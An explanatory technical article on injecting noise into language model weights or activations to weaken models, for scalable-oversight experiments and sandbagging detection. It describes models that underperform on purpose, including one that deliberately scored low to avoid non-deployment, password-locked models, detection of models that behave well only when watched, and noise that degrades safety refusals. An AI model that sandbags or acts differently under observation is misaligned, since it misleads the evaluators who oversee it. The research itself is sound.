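# Injecting noise into language model weights or activations to degrade capability

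## What it means to weaken a language model with noise

A language model is a program that predicts text, and almost everything it can do depends on a very large set of numbers learned in training. Adding random noise to each of those numbers, or to the signals the program computes from them, tends to make the model worse at its tasks. Very small amounts of noise often have no effect that a test can detect, while large amounts reduce the output to gibberish. With an amount in between, the model may still work but less well, so a researcher might be able to use noise to weaken a capable model to roughly the level an experiment needs.

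### Inside the model

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns during training. A fairly small modern model has several billion of them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular piece of text, and they change with every input.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, often abbreviated MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, which is the reason *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives for the name "residual stream". If h(l) stands for the vector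 after layer l, then, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output of layer l + feed-forward output of layer l.

Later papers usually credit this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It matters here because a disturbance that enters the stream at an early layer carries forward in the running sum, so every later layer computes from the disturbed values.

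After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Computing those probabilities from the input is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes. A multiple-choice question may need only one, for the letter. Noise has many more chances to cause errors in a long answer, because a wrong token near the start becomes part of the input for every later pass.

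### Noise and its scale

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, here centred on zero, so positive and negative values are equally likely. The standard deviation, σ, sets the width of the curve. About two thirds of the values fall between −σ and +σ, and about 95% fall between −2σ and +2σ. The noise carries no information about the task. Experimenters adjust σ, also called the noise scale, to make the noise larger or smaller.

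Weight noise changes the model's parameters. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add an independent Gaussian value to each parameter they perturb, then test the altered model. The random values usually stay fixed for a whole evaluation, so all the results come from a single altered model, which anyone with the same values can reproduce. Activation noise leaves the weights unchanged and alters the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) add noise to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, at the tokens of one chosen sentence.

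A noise draw is one particular set of random values. Reusing the same random seed, the starting number of a random-number generator, makes the draw repeatable. Two draws with the same σ produce different damaged models, which may score differently. Researchers therefore repeat each measurement. Tice and colleagues, for example, ran five trials per test.

How strongly noise with a given σ disturbs a model depends on the typical size of the values it is added to. If σ is 0.01, the noise changes weights with a typical size of 1 by about 1%, and weights with a typical size of 0.02 by about half. Relative noise accounts for this by dividing the size of the noise by the typical size of the values. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar correction into its method by multiplying each selected weight by one plus a random value,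 so that large weights receive large disturbances.

Comparing models by raw σ can be very misleading. Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight models on easy comprehension questions about two sentences, one of them noised. Mistral-Small-24B kept at least 95% accuracy up to a σ of 0.004, while Seed-OSS-36B kept it up to 0.27. Some of that nearly seventyfold difference probably reflects the typical size of each model's activations rather than its robustness to noise.

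A response curve plots the benchmark score against σ. It begins with a flat plateau, where the noise is too small to change the score, followed by a steep fall called the collapse. The collapse ends either in incoherent output or at chance level, the score expected from guessing. Chance level is 25% on four-option questions and close to zero on a mathematics problem that asks for a written number.

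### Why anyone would want a weaker model

Interest in deliberately weakened language models comes largely from research on scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. No system was broadly more capable than people at the time, so researchers could not directly practise supervising one.

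They got around this with an experimental design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. The non-experts represent humanity facing a system that knows more than people do, and the experts provide a check that humanity would not have in that situation.

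Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with a language model while they answered exam questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, or questions about stories of some 5,000 words. The design assumes overseers who lack something that the model can supply, so for the stories the experimenters allowed only five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. One of the five participants on each task was still too good, and the researchers left that person out of the results. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84% without the model, against 57% for the other four. With the model's help, the remaining participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result is encouraging, but the experiment also illustrates how clumsy the available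 ways of setting an overseer's ability were.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they also trained the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

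(score of the strong model trained on weak labels − score of the weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − score of the weak supervisor).

A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's weakness did not lower the strong model's score. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. The supervisor's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the choice of supervisor affects the result. Burns and colleagues could choose from a series of OpenAI models spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Researchers without such a series are limited to the model sizes that others have released.

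The same need arises in research on debate, where two capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models in place of human judges, which is cheaper and faster, and varied the judge's strength to control the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Earlier studies had mostly handicapped the judge by hiding a source text from it. Kenton and colleagues thought this was too narrow, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and mathematics as well as in what they have read.

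The size of the capability gap affects whether oversight succeeds. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on how capable the overseer is and how capable the system under supervision is. Yet experimenters still set the gap roughly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used public benchmark rankings to help choose their debater and model judges, and acknowledge that these rankings are a limited measure of the difference in capability.

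Another option would be a weakened supervisor, a capable model that an experimenter has deliberately made worse so that it can stand in for a less capable overseer. In principle, the experimenter could keep the same model throughout and change only its ability, in small steps, whereas switching between released models also changes the training data and the style of answering.

### Other ways to get a weak model

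Adding noise is one of several ways to get a weaker model. A smaller model is weak because it has learned less, but it comes only in the sizes that somebody has trained. An earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, is weak for the same reason but is available only where developers publish such copies, as the developers of the Olmo models do. Instructing a model to do badly requires no training but leaves its ability intact. Tice and colleagues, for example, told one family of models to perform like a far less intelligent system and to get the answers wrong. Password-locking trains a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless a password appears in the prompt, so it needs a training run and, in its usual form, access to the weak model it is meant to replace.

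Adding noise seems to avoid these drawbacks. It needs no training and no data about the task, and it has one adjustable number that can take any value. Tice and colleagues contrast this with methods for recovering hidden abilities that depend on hand-made training sets for each subject. Adding noise does require permission to alter the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot do not normally have.

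Yang and colleagues study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They wanted to impair a model's ability to name pictures by degrees so that they could compare its errors with those of patients. They chose Gaussian weight noise over deleting connections or switching activations off, partly because it is "graded and continuous". Their mildest settings lowered the share of pictures that the model named correctly by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, and their most severe left only 10 to 25% correct. This shows that noise can produce intermediate degrees of impairment in at least one model and task, but the settings varied the layer and the share of units affected as well as σ, so the results don't prove that σ alone gives fine control.

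### Sandbagging and the source of much of the evidence

Much of the evidence on how noise lowers performance comes from research that uses noise to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation by a model or its developer. Companies and governments use capability tests to judge how risky a model is, and a low score can spare a developer some restrictions. A model can also sandbag without its developer's involvement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a goal in mathematics research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. Its score dropped, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

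Testing a detector requires models whose hidden ability is known beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models for a closely related purpose, to find out whether further training could recover a hidden ability. They trained each model to give strong answers to prompts with the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor programs of a model with 1 billion. Entering the password reveals what the model can do, which gives the experimenter a reference score.

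Tice and colleagues reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, which would raise the score. To look for such a rise, they increased σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, tested the model at each step, and computed the improvement ratio φ = m/b, where b is the score without noise and m is the best score in the sweep. They stopped at 0.01 because the models they tested became incoherent beyond it.

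The control group is the useful part of this work for a study of weakening. A detector must not flag honest models, so Tice and colleagues ran ordinary models through the same sweep, tracing a response curve over a hundred noise levels in each run. The improvement ratio is less helpful because it keeps only the highest point of the curve and discards the decline, so two honest models with a φ near 1 could lose their ability in quite different ways.

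Anyone who hopes to use noise to make a weakened supervisor needs to know how performance falls as σ grows, and in particular whether it falls gradually enough between the plateau and the collapse to be usable. They also need to know whether a given σ brings the model to a chosen score, and whether it does so again with a fresh draw of noise or on a different task. Finally, they need to know what kind of weak model the noise produces. A noised model and a smaller model might both answer half of a test correctly but miss different questions, and a model trained on the noised model's answers would then learn from different mistakes than one trained on the smaller model's.

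## How noise is added to weights and to activations

Noise with a given standard deviation σ changes small values proportionally more than large ones, so its effect varies from one part of a model to another. The effect also depends on whether the experimenter draws the random values once or redraws them repeatedly.

### Noise in the weights

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the inputs,

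W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ,

where W₁ to Wₙ are the weights in one row of the matrix. Weight noise replaces W with

W′ = W + E,

where each entry of E is an independent draw from N(0, σ²), the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The layer now computes W′x = Wx + Ex. Wx is the correct output and Ex is the error.

The size of the error follows from two rules about variance, the square of the standard deviation. Multiplying a random value by x₁ multiplies its variance by x₁², and the variances of independent values add. The error in one output therefore has variance σ²(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) and standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of the input vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

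Whether an error of σ‖x‖ is large depends on the size of the correct output. Let w be the root mean square, or RMS, of the weights: square them, take the average, then take the square root. If a row of weights has no particular relation to the input, the same arithmetic gives a typical output of w‖x‖. Dividing one by the other gives

relative noise = σ‖x‖ ÷ w‖x‖ = σ/w.

The length of the input cancels out, and only the ratio of the noise to the weights remains.

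A layer with 4,096 inputs, each of size about 1, has an input norm ‖x‖ of 64. If its weights have an RMS of 0.02 (an illustrative figure), a typical correct output is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28. With σ = 0.002, the error has a standard deviation of 0.128, or 10% of the output. With σ = 0.01, it has a standard deviation of 0.64, or 50%. If the weights had an RMS of 0.1 instead, σ = 0.01 would produce only 10% noise. In a model with the smaller weights, Tice and colleagues' sweep of σ from 0 to 0.01 would increase the noise from 0 to 50% in steps of half a percentage point. A report of σ is much more useful if it also gives the RMS of each weight matrix, which anyone with access to the weights can compute.

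The formula σ/w holds when a row of weights and the input point in unrelated directions, but training produces some rows that line up with particular inputs and respond strongly to them. Suppose the angle between a row and the input in the example has a cosine of 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The row's output is then about 8.2 instead of 1.28, and an error of 0.128 is less than 2% of it. With σ = 0.01, the error is still less than 8%. So a model may go on working when the noise reaches a sizeable fraction of its typical weight, because the noise disturbs strong signals much less, in proportion, than weak ones.

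The calculation also covers only one matrix. A simple feed-forward network has two in succession. If each adds 10% independent noise, and the function between them leaves the relative noise roughly unchanged, the combined noise is about √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 14%. The network's output then enters the residual stream, and later layers apply their own noisy weights to it. No simple formula gives the total error at the end of the model, or how many answers it will change.

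Using one σ for the whole model also produces different relative noise in different parameters. Noise that badly distorts the small weights in the large matrices barely changes normalisation gains (parameters that rescale the vectors between layers) that are close to 1. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, avoid much of this problem by defining σ relative to the scale of each weight tensor (a matrix or other block of parameters). A σ of 0.1 in their work therefore does not mean the same thing as 0.1 in work that uses absolute noise. The multiplicative noise of Yang and colleagues goes further by scaling with each individual weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

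### Two ways to run a sweep

An experimenter can trace a response curve by drawing a single set of random values Z with a standard deviation of 1 and then rescaling it:

W′ = W + σZ.

If Z stays fixed as σ increases, every weight moves away from its original value in a straight line. Drawing a new Z at every value of σ instead means that each point on the curve comes from a model damaged by different noise. Tice and colleagues describe their sweep in this second way.

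A post on the forum LessWrong, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, uses rescaling. Its author added noise to every parameter of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on 350 grade-school mathematics problems, using ten random seeds and five noise levels. Each line in the resulting chart follows one seed as the noise grows. The author is not completely certain that the code kept the same random pattern at every level, and recommends that anyone extending the work test for it. The mistake is easy to make because a program that keeps drawing from the same random-number generator will produce new values each time without any error message.

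Rescaling a single noise sample tends to give a smoother curve, because neighbouring values of σ produce nearly the same model and only a few answers change between them. This smoothness can mislead because it shows only that neighbouring points are related, and a different seed may give an equally smooth curve with a different shape. A single curve may also fall and then rise. In the LessWrong experiment, a small amount of noise sometimes lowered the score of a model instructed to underperform, and scaling up the same noise then raised it.

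When new noise is drawn at each σ, neighbouring points differ in both σ and the random values, so the curve looks jagged even if the average effect of noise is smooth. But each point is an independent sample, so averaging neighbouring points roughly estimates the average effect of noise of about that size. Rescaling a single draw cannot provide that estimate without more seeds.

The choice also affects the improvement ratio φ, because φ depends on the best score in a sweep. Suppose an honest model scores 60%, and small amounts of noise leave its average score unchanged but scatter individual scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores will, on average, be about two and a half standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 65%. φ is then about 1.08, even though the noise hasn't improved the model. Rescaling one draw reduces this effect, because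 the 100 models are closely related and so have far fewer independent chances of scoring high by luck.

To study how performance declines, it is probably best to rescale each of several noise draws. The experimenter can then see how each draw affects performance as the noise level changes, and how much the results differ between draws. However, the number of evaluations rises quickly. The LessWrong design needs 50 for each prompt, and a sweep of 100 levels with five seeds needs 500. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which also tested noise as a way of detecting sandbagging, mentions the number of evaluations as a drawback for long tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

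### Low-rank weight noise

Adding noise directly to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes almost 17 million random values. Tice and colleagues used direct noise on all the weights, but they also used a cheaper method that adds noise to a model's linear layers through LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. With the scaling factor written out, as Gan and colleagues do for their own adapters, the layer uses

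W + γBA, with γ = α/r.

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is the rank of the adapter. The experimenter chooses α. Filling B and A with random values instead of trained ones makes the adapter a source of noise. At rank 8, the adapter for the matrix above needs 65,536 random values, 1/256 as many as direct noise needs. The experimenter can also remove or replace the noise without changing the original weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used the same technique.

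The difficulty is to work out which noise scale in the adapter corresponds to a given σ in the weights. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues use the conversion

σ_LoRA = r^(1/4) × √σ_direct,

where σ_LoRA is the standard deviation of the entries in A and B, and σ_direct is that of the direct noise the adapter is meant to match. The square root has a clear reason. Each entry of BA is a sum of products of two random values, so doubling the noise in both matrices makes the product four times as large. The factor r^(1/4) rests on a postulate, and it is here that the conversion needs care.

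The size of the noise that reaches the weights is easy to calculate. One entry of BA is a sum of r products, each with variance σ_LoRA⁴. The sum has variance r × σ_LoRA⁴ and therefore standard deviation √r × σ_LoRA². According to the conversion formula, σ_LoRA² equals √r × σ_direct. Putting this in gives

standard deviation of an entry of BA = √r × √r × σ_direct = r × σ_direct.

At rank 8, the product is eight times as noisy as the direct noise it is supposed to match. Whether the scaling factor γ corrects this depends on α. If α is 1, γ is 1/8 and the match is exact. If α equals the rank, as in the adapters of Gan and colleagues, γ is 1 and the noise stays eight times too large. If α is 16, γ is 2 and the noise is sixteen times too large. For a target σ of 0.001, these three settings add noise of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016 to the weights. In a layer whose weights have an RMS of 0.02, the noise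 is 5%, 40% and 80% of that RMS.

Tice and colleagues supplement the postulate with an empirical comparison of adapter noise and direct noise. This comparison can support the conversion for the models, rank and adapter settings it covers, but the formula still isn't safe to copy into software with a different α. The mismatch is more serious for comparing values of σ between studies, or reusing a setting that worked elsewhere, than for detecting sandbagging, where the experimenter searches a range of σ and only needs to cover the useful part.

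Research on evolution strategies offers a conversion that does not have this problem. Evolution strategies train a model by trying many random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that score well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces a version called EGGROLL, which builds its random changes as

E = (1/√r) × ABᵀ,

where A and B are again thin random matrices (Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged). If their entries have a standard deviation of 1, so do the entries of E, whatever the rank. Multiplying E by σ then gives noise of size σ. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) points out that without the division by √r the variance would grow with the rank, and σ would lose its meaning as a setting. In terms of the LoRA formula, the equivalent correction with γ = 1 is σ_LoRA = √σ_direct ÷ r^(1/4).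 The factor r^(1/4) divides instead of multiplying.

Low-rank noise differs from direct noise even when their entries are matched in size. At rank 8, the adapter's error for any input is a combination of the same eight directions, a restriction that direct noise does not have. The strength of low-rank noise also varies more from one input to another, with a standard deviation of about 25% of its mean at rank 8, compared with about 1% for direct noise in a layer with 4,096 outputs. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) describes the extreme case of rank 1, where the possible disturbances occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of all matrices, even though their variances and correlations match those of ordinary Gaussian noise.

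This difference mostly averages out in training. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, under a simplified model of the training objective, using rank-1 noise instead of full Gaussian noise increases the sampling variance by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096. But an evolution strategy averages over many small random changes, whereas someone who weakens a model keeps a single random change, often a large one. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of noise would impair an individual model equally.

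### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, write activation noise as

A′ = A + ε, with each entry of ε drawn from N(0, σ²),

where A stands for the activations at one layer. They wanted to know whether noise would weaken the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Their program used forward pre-hooks, small functions that run just before part of the network and can change its input. It added noise at all the activation layers with the same σ, and it drew new values on every forward pass.

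In the paper, each model has its own range of σ, so the same σ may not have the same effect on different models. Each range was found by running single trials at values such as 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, then narrowing to values that changed the score significantly but still left the output readable. The curves therefore deliberately leave out most of the plateau and the incoherent end of the collapse. Anyone repeating the work also faces inconsistent notation, because the paper gives the distribution as N(0, σ²) in its formula and as N(0, σ) in the explanation. A program that treated 0.01 as the variance would use a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times what the formula implies.

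In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) added noise to activations to identify models that behave well only when they are likely to be caught misbehaving. They added one noise vector at a single middle layer, layer 15 of LLaMA-13B, and gradually increased the number they multiplied it by. Before this scaling, the noise vector had the same length as a vector they had obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts. The size of the noise was therefore set relative to how far the activations move when the content of a prompt changes in a particular way.

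*Poser* drew the components of its noise vector from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so they were all positive. This was also unusual, because noise is normally centred on zero. About three quarters of the squared length of such a vector lies in the single direction in which all components are equal. Two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a new draw would have repeated much of the old one, whereas two zero-mean Gaussian vectors with thousands of components are almost at right angles. Clymer and colleagues report that Gaussian noise was equally effective, which suggests that the off-zero centring didn't matter for detection. They do not compare how much ability the two kinds of noise destroy.

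An experimenter can also fix the length of the vector, R, instead of the standard deviation of its entries, σ. Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this by adding one random vector of length R at layer 7 of 28, then repeating the test with other vectors of the same length. A Gaussian vector with d entries has a length of about σ√d. With 4,096 entries, σ = 0.01 corresponds to R = 0.64, and the actual length varies by only about 1% between draws. The choice between fixing σ and fixing R matters when models have different widths, because doubling the number of entries at the same σ makes the vector about 41% longer.

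When noise is added at several layers, its total size depends on whether each layer gets a new random sample or the same one. If an experimenter adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to the residual stream at 12 layers, and the model carries it forward unchanged, the total has a standard deviation of √12 × σ, or about 3.5σ, because positive and negative values partly cancel. Using the same sample at all 12 layers would give 12σ. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), which adds uniform noise to the feed-forward activations to see how much a model's answers vary, reuses one sample across the selected layers for this reason. The 12σ figure applies only to noise that enters the stream directly. If each layer's own output matrix acts on the noise first, the same sample will generally come out in a different direction at each layer, and the total will be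 much closer to that of independent noise.

The last choice is whether to draw new noise as the model writes. Adding the same vector at every token shifts all the activations at that layer by the same amount, much like changing one set of constants in the model, so the differences between tokens at that layer stay the same. Drawing new noise for each token changes those differences too. Most programs that generate text store some intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the noise on an earlier token stays fixed for the rest of the answer. If a program doesn't store these results, every forward pass adds new noise to the whole text, including the question.

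### Why depth changes the meaning of σ

In most of the models measured so far, the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, their length grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network, and almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. Noise that amounts to 10% of the stream at layer 5 would be only about 2% at layer 41 with the same σ. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts grow at a similar rate through much of the network, so noise added to them is also relatively weaker in late layers. In some models, however, the stream shrinks over part of the network, and the vector at the first position in the text often grows much more steeply than the rest in the early layers.

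Normalisation also affects what the noise does. Before an attention or feed-forward part uses the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, usually by dividing it by its RMS. Let s be the RMS of the clean vector. Adding independent noise of size σ increases the RMS to about √(s² + σ²), so after the division

- the original signal has size s ÷ √(s² + σ²)
- the noise has size σ ÷ √(s² + σ²).

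When σ is a tenth of s, the signal keeps 99.5% of its size and the noise is about 10%. When the two are equal, each is about 71%. When σ is three times s, the signal falls to 32% and the noise reaches 95%. Because normalisation holds the total size constant, large noise shrinks the signal as well as adding errors to it. If an experimenter adds the noise after normalisation, σ is easier to compare across layers, because the vectors there have a similar size at every depth apart from the effect of the learned gains. A description such as "noise at layer 20" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the position within the layer.

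The growth of the residual stream affects weight noise less. The noise causes an error of σ‖x‖, and ‖x‖ stays roughly the same at all depths for a matrix that receives normalised input. Differences between layers then come mainly from the size of the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the weights that determine what the attention layers write to the stream also tend to grow with depth, so a constant σ would still be smaller relative to the weights in later layers.

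In tests on a password-locked mathematics model, less activation noise was needed at later layers to start lowering the model's performance with the password. One possible explanation is that the model has fewer layers left to compensate for a late disturbance. Dividing σ by the typical size of the activations makes the amount of noise comparable between layers, but it does not make the layers equally sensitive.

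Dropout adds noise in proportion to each activation, so the relative noise doesn't depend on the scale of a model's activations. It sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. For an entry of size a, the result has a standard deviation of a × √(p/(1 − p)). The relative noise is therefore about 33% at p = 0.1 and 100% at p = 0.5 in any model.

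Fornasiere and colleagues tested dropout and Gaussian noise at the same places in the same eight models. The largest usable Gaussian σ varied nearly seventyfold across the models, while the largest usable dropout rate ranged only from p = 0.46 to p = 0.86. By the formula above, those dropout rates correspond to relative noise levels of about 92% and 248%, which differ by a factor of less than 3. Unlike Gaussian noise, dropout affects large entries most, and they applied both only to the tokens of one sentence. Still, the much smaller spread for dropout suggests that most of the apparent difference in the models' robustness to Gaussian noise came from the size of their activations.

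Different kinds of noise can have different effects inside the model, even at similar strength. Most of the eight models could learn from labelled examples in the prompt to tell which of the two kinds of noise had affected a sentence, and their accuracy often improved with more examples. Fornasiere and colleagues leave to future work uniform noise and quantization, which introduces rounding errors by storing numbers with fewer digits.

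### Repeatable and changing errors

For a single token at a single layer, weight noise and activation noise can be indistinguishable. Weight noise produces an error with standard deviation σ‖x‖ in each output, and adding Gaussian noise of that size directly to the output produces the same distribution of errors. In the earlier example, where ‖x‖ was 64, weight noise with σ = 0.002 has the same immediate effect as activation noise with σ = 0.128, so a value of σ for one method is not a guide to the other.

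The difference appears when the model processes more than one token. With weight noise, the error Ex depends on the input, and the same input always leads to the same error, so the result is in effect a new model with consistent faults. For two different inputs, the correlation between the errors equals the cosine of the angle between the input vectors. Inputs that point in nearly the same direction receive nearly the same error, and inputs at right angles receive unrelated ones. A fixed activation vector adds the same error to every input. Fresh activation noise can give the same word in the same sentence a different error each time the model runs.

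Asking the same question repeatedly can recover some of the ability lost to activation noise if the noise is redrawn on each attempt. Suppose a model with such noise has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently on each attempt. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises the chance to about 84%. A model with fixed weight noise that always picks its most probable token will normally give the same answer all five times, so voting doesn't help. Two models with the same score on a single run could therefore differ considerably in how much ability a user can recover. An experimenter using noise to weaken a supervisor would have to decide whether to allow such recovery.

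An experimenter can add activation noise to one sentence and leave the question intact, as in the tests by Fornasiere and colleagues, or start adding it partway through an answer, whereas weight noise affects everything the model processes. Once weight noise has been added, the model runs normally and at its usual speed, and researchers can share exactly the same weakened model by saving a copy. Reproducing a run with fresh activation noise requires the same seed, order of random draws and method of storing earlier tokens, because a change in any of them can give the model different errors.

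## How performance falls as noise grows

As noise grows, benchmark scores usually hold steady and then collapse, but the exact shape of the curve depends partly on what the experimenter measures. The probability that a model assigns to correct text declines smoothly, even with very little noise. The number of correct answers can stay the same for longer, then drop sharply over a narrow range of noise levels.

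### The plateau and the collapse

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured response curves for three open models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They produced each curve by rescaling a single noise draw and report that other draws gave nearly identical curves.

The experiments used four benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and HumanEval tests whether short programs written by the model work when run. AdvBench measures how often the model responds safely to harmful requests, so it tests safety training more than ability. All four score each answer as pass or fail.

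Qwen2.5-7B kept the same score on MMLU (0.76) and GSM8K (0.84) up to σ = 0.0015. Its safety score stayed at 1 up to σ = 0.001. These are some of its scores on HumanEval:

| σ | HumanEval score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 101% |
| 0.002 | 0.86 | 98% |
| 0.003 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 84% |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 51% |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 | 13% |
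| 0.006 | 0 | 0% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the score changes up to σ = 0.002 amount to only a few problems. The score fell by 12 percentage points between σ = 0.002 and 0.004, then by the remaining 74 points, to zero, between 0.004 and 0.006. Raising σ by 10%, from 0.005 to 0.0055, cut the score from 0.45 to 0.11.

Chen and colleagues call the flat part of the curve a basin because their charts plot scores upside down, which puts a good model at the bottom. They describe the scores inside the basin as "literally unchanged". That fits the MMLU and GSM8K results, but the coding curve slopes gently between the flat part and the collapse, and in that range the model does a little worse but still solves most of the problems.

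How long a plateau is therefore depends on how much loss the experimenter is willing to ignore. Chen and colleagues also give a looser definition that makes this explicit. A model has a plateau of size σ if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ,

where θ stands for the original weights, ε for noise with standard deviation σ, S for the benchmark score, E for the average over noise draws, and τ for the largest loss that the experimenter tolerates. If the single draw in the table is typical, the coding plateau ends near σ = 0.002 for a tolerance of 2 percentage points and near 0.003 for a tolerance of 10.

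The plateau was wider in larger models. Chen and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a smooth curve without a clear plateau, while the 32-billion-parameter model had a plateau nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one. These widths are in absolute σ, so they don't account for differences in the typical size of the weights. If the larger model has smaller weights, as wider networks often do, the difference in plateau width is even greater when noise is measured relative to the weights.

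Easier tasks also tended to have wider plateaus. MMLU had a wider one than GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In Llama and Qwen, coding ability collapsed at lower noise than general knowledge, so one σ can ruin a model's programming while leaving its general knowledge intact. Chen and colleagues found a similar order in three models that accept images, where reading text in a picture survived more noise than reasoning about charts. The order varies between models. Safe responses collapsed at about the same noise as general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but at much lower noise in Mistral.

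### How typical a flat direction is

A set of random values, one for each weight, defines a direction in which the noise moves the model. A model with 7 billion parameters has too many directions to test them all, so Chen and colleagues estimated the share of random directions that leave a score unchanged. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the lowest true success rate reasonably compatible with the number of successes in a random sample. If all 100 sampled directions left the score unchanged, the bound would be about 95%, because a lower true rate would very rarely produce 100 successes in a row.

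For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, researchers conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions keep the score unchanged at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02, the figure is 65%.

These noise scales are hard to reconcile with the raw scores. In the sweep, the same model's safety score stayed constant only up to σ = 0.001, and its coding score had reached zero by 0.006. Some labels are probably ten times too large. Chen and colleagues describe the test as covering values from 0 to 0.003, and they give another noise scale from the same analysis as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. If 0.01 and 0.02 should be 0.001 and 0.002, the test and the sweep agree. The test then supports the claim that flat directions are common, but over a much shorter range than the stated σ suggests.

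The test also measures safe responses, which a model might still give after losing a lot of knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about mathematics or coding. For those tasks, the case for a typical plateau depends on the similarity of the few draws that Chen and colleagues compared.

Even when most directions are flat, some can be harmful. Chen and colleagues also used an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging change of a given length. Along that direction, all the measured abilities disappeared at the smallest step they tried. Random noise almost never points that way, because in a space with billions of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular one. The plateau is therefore specific to random noise, and a much smaller, deliberately chosen change can ruin a model.

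### An earlier finding of gradual decline

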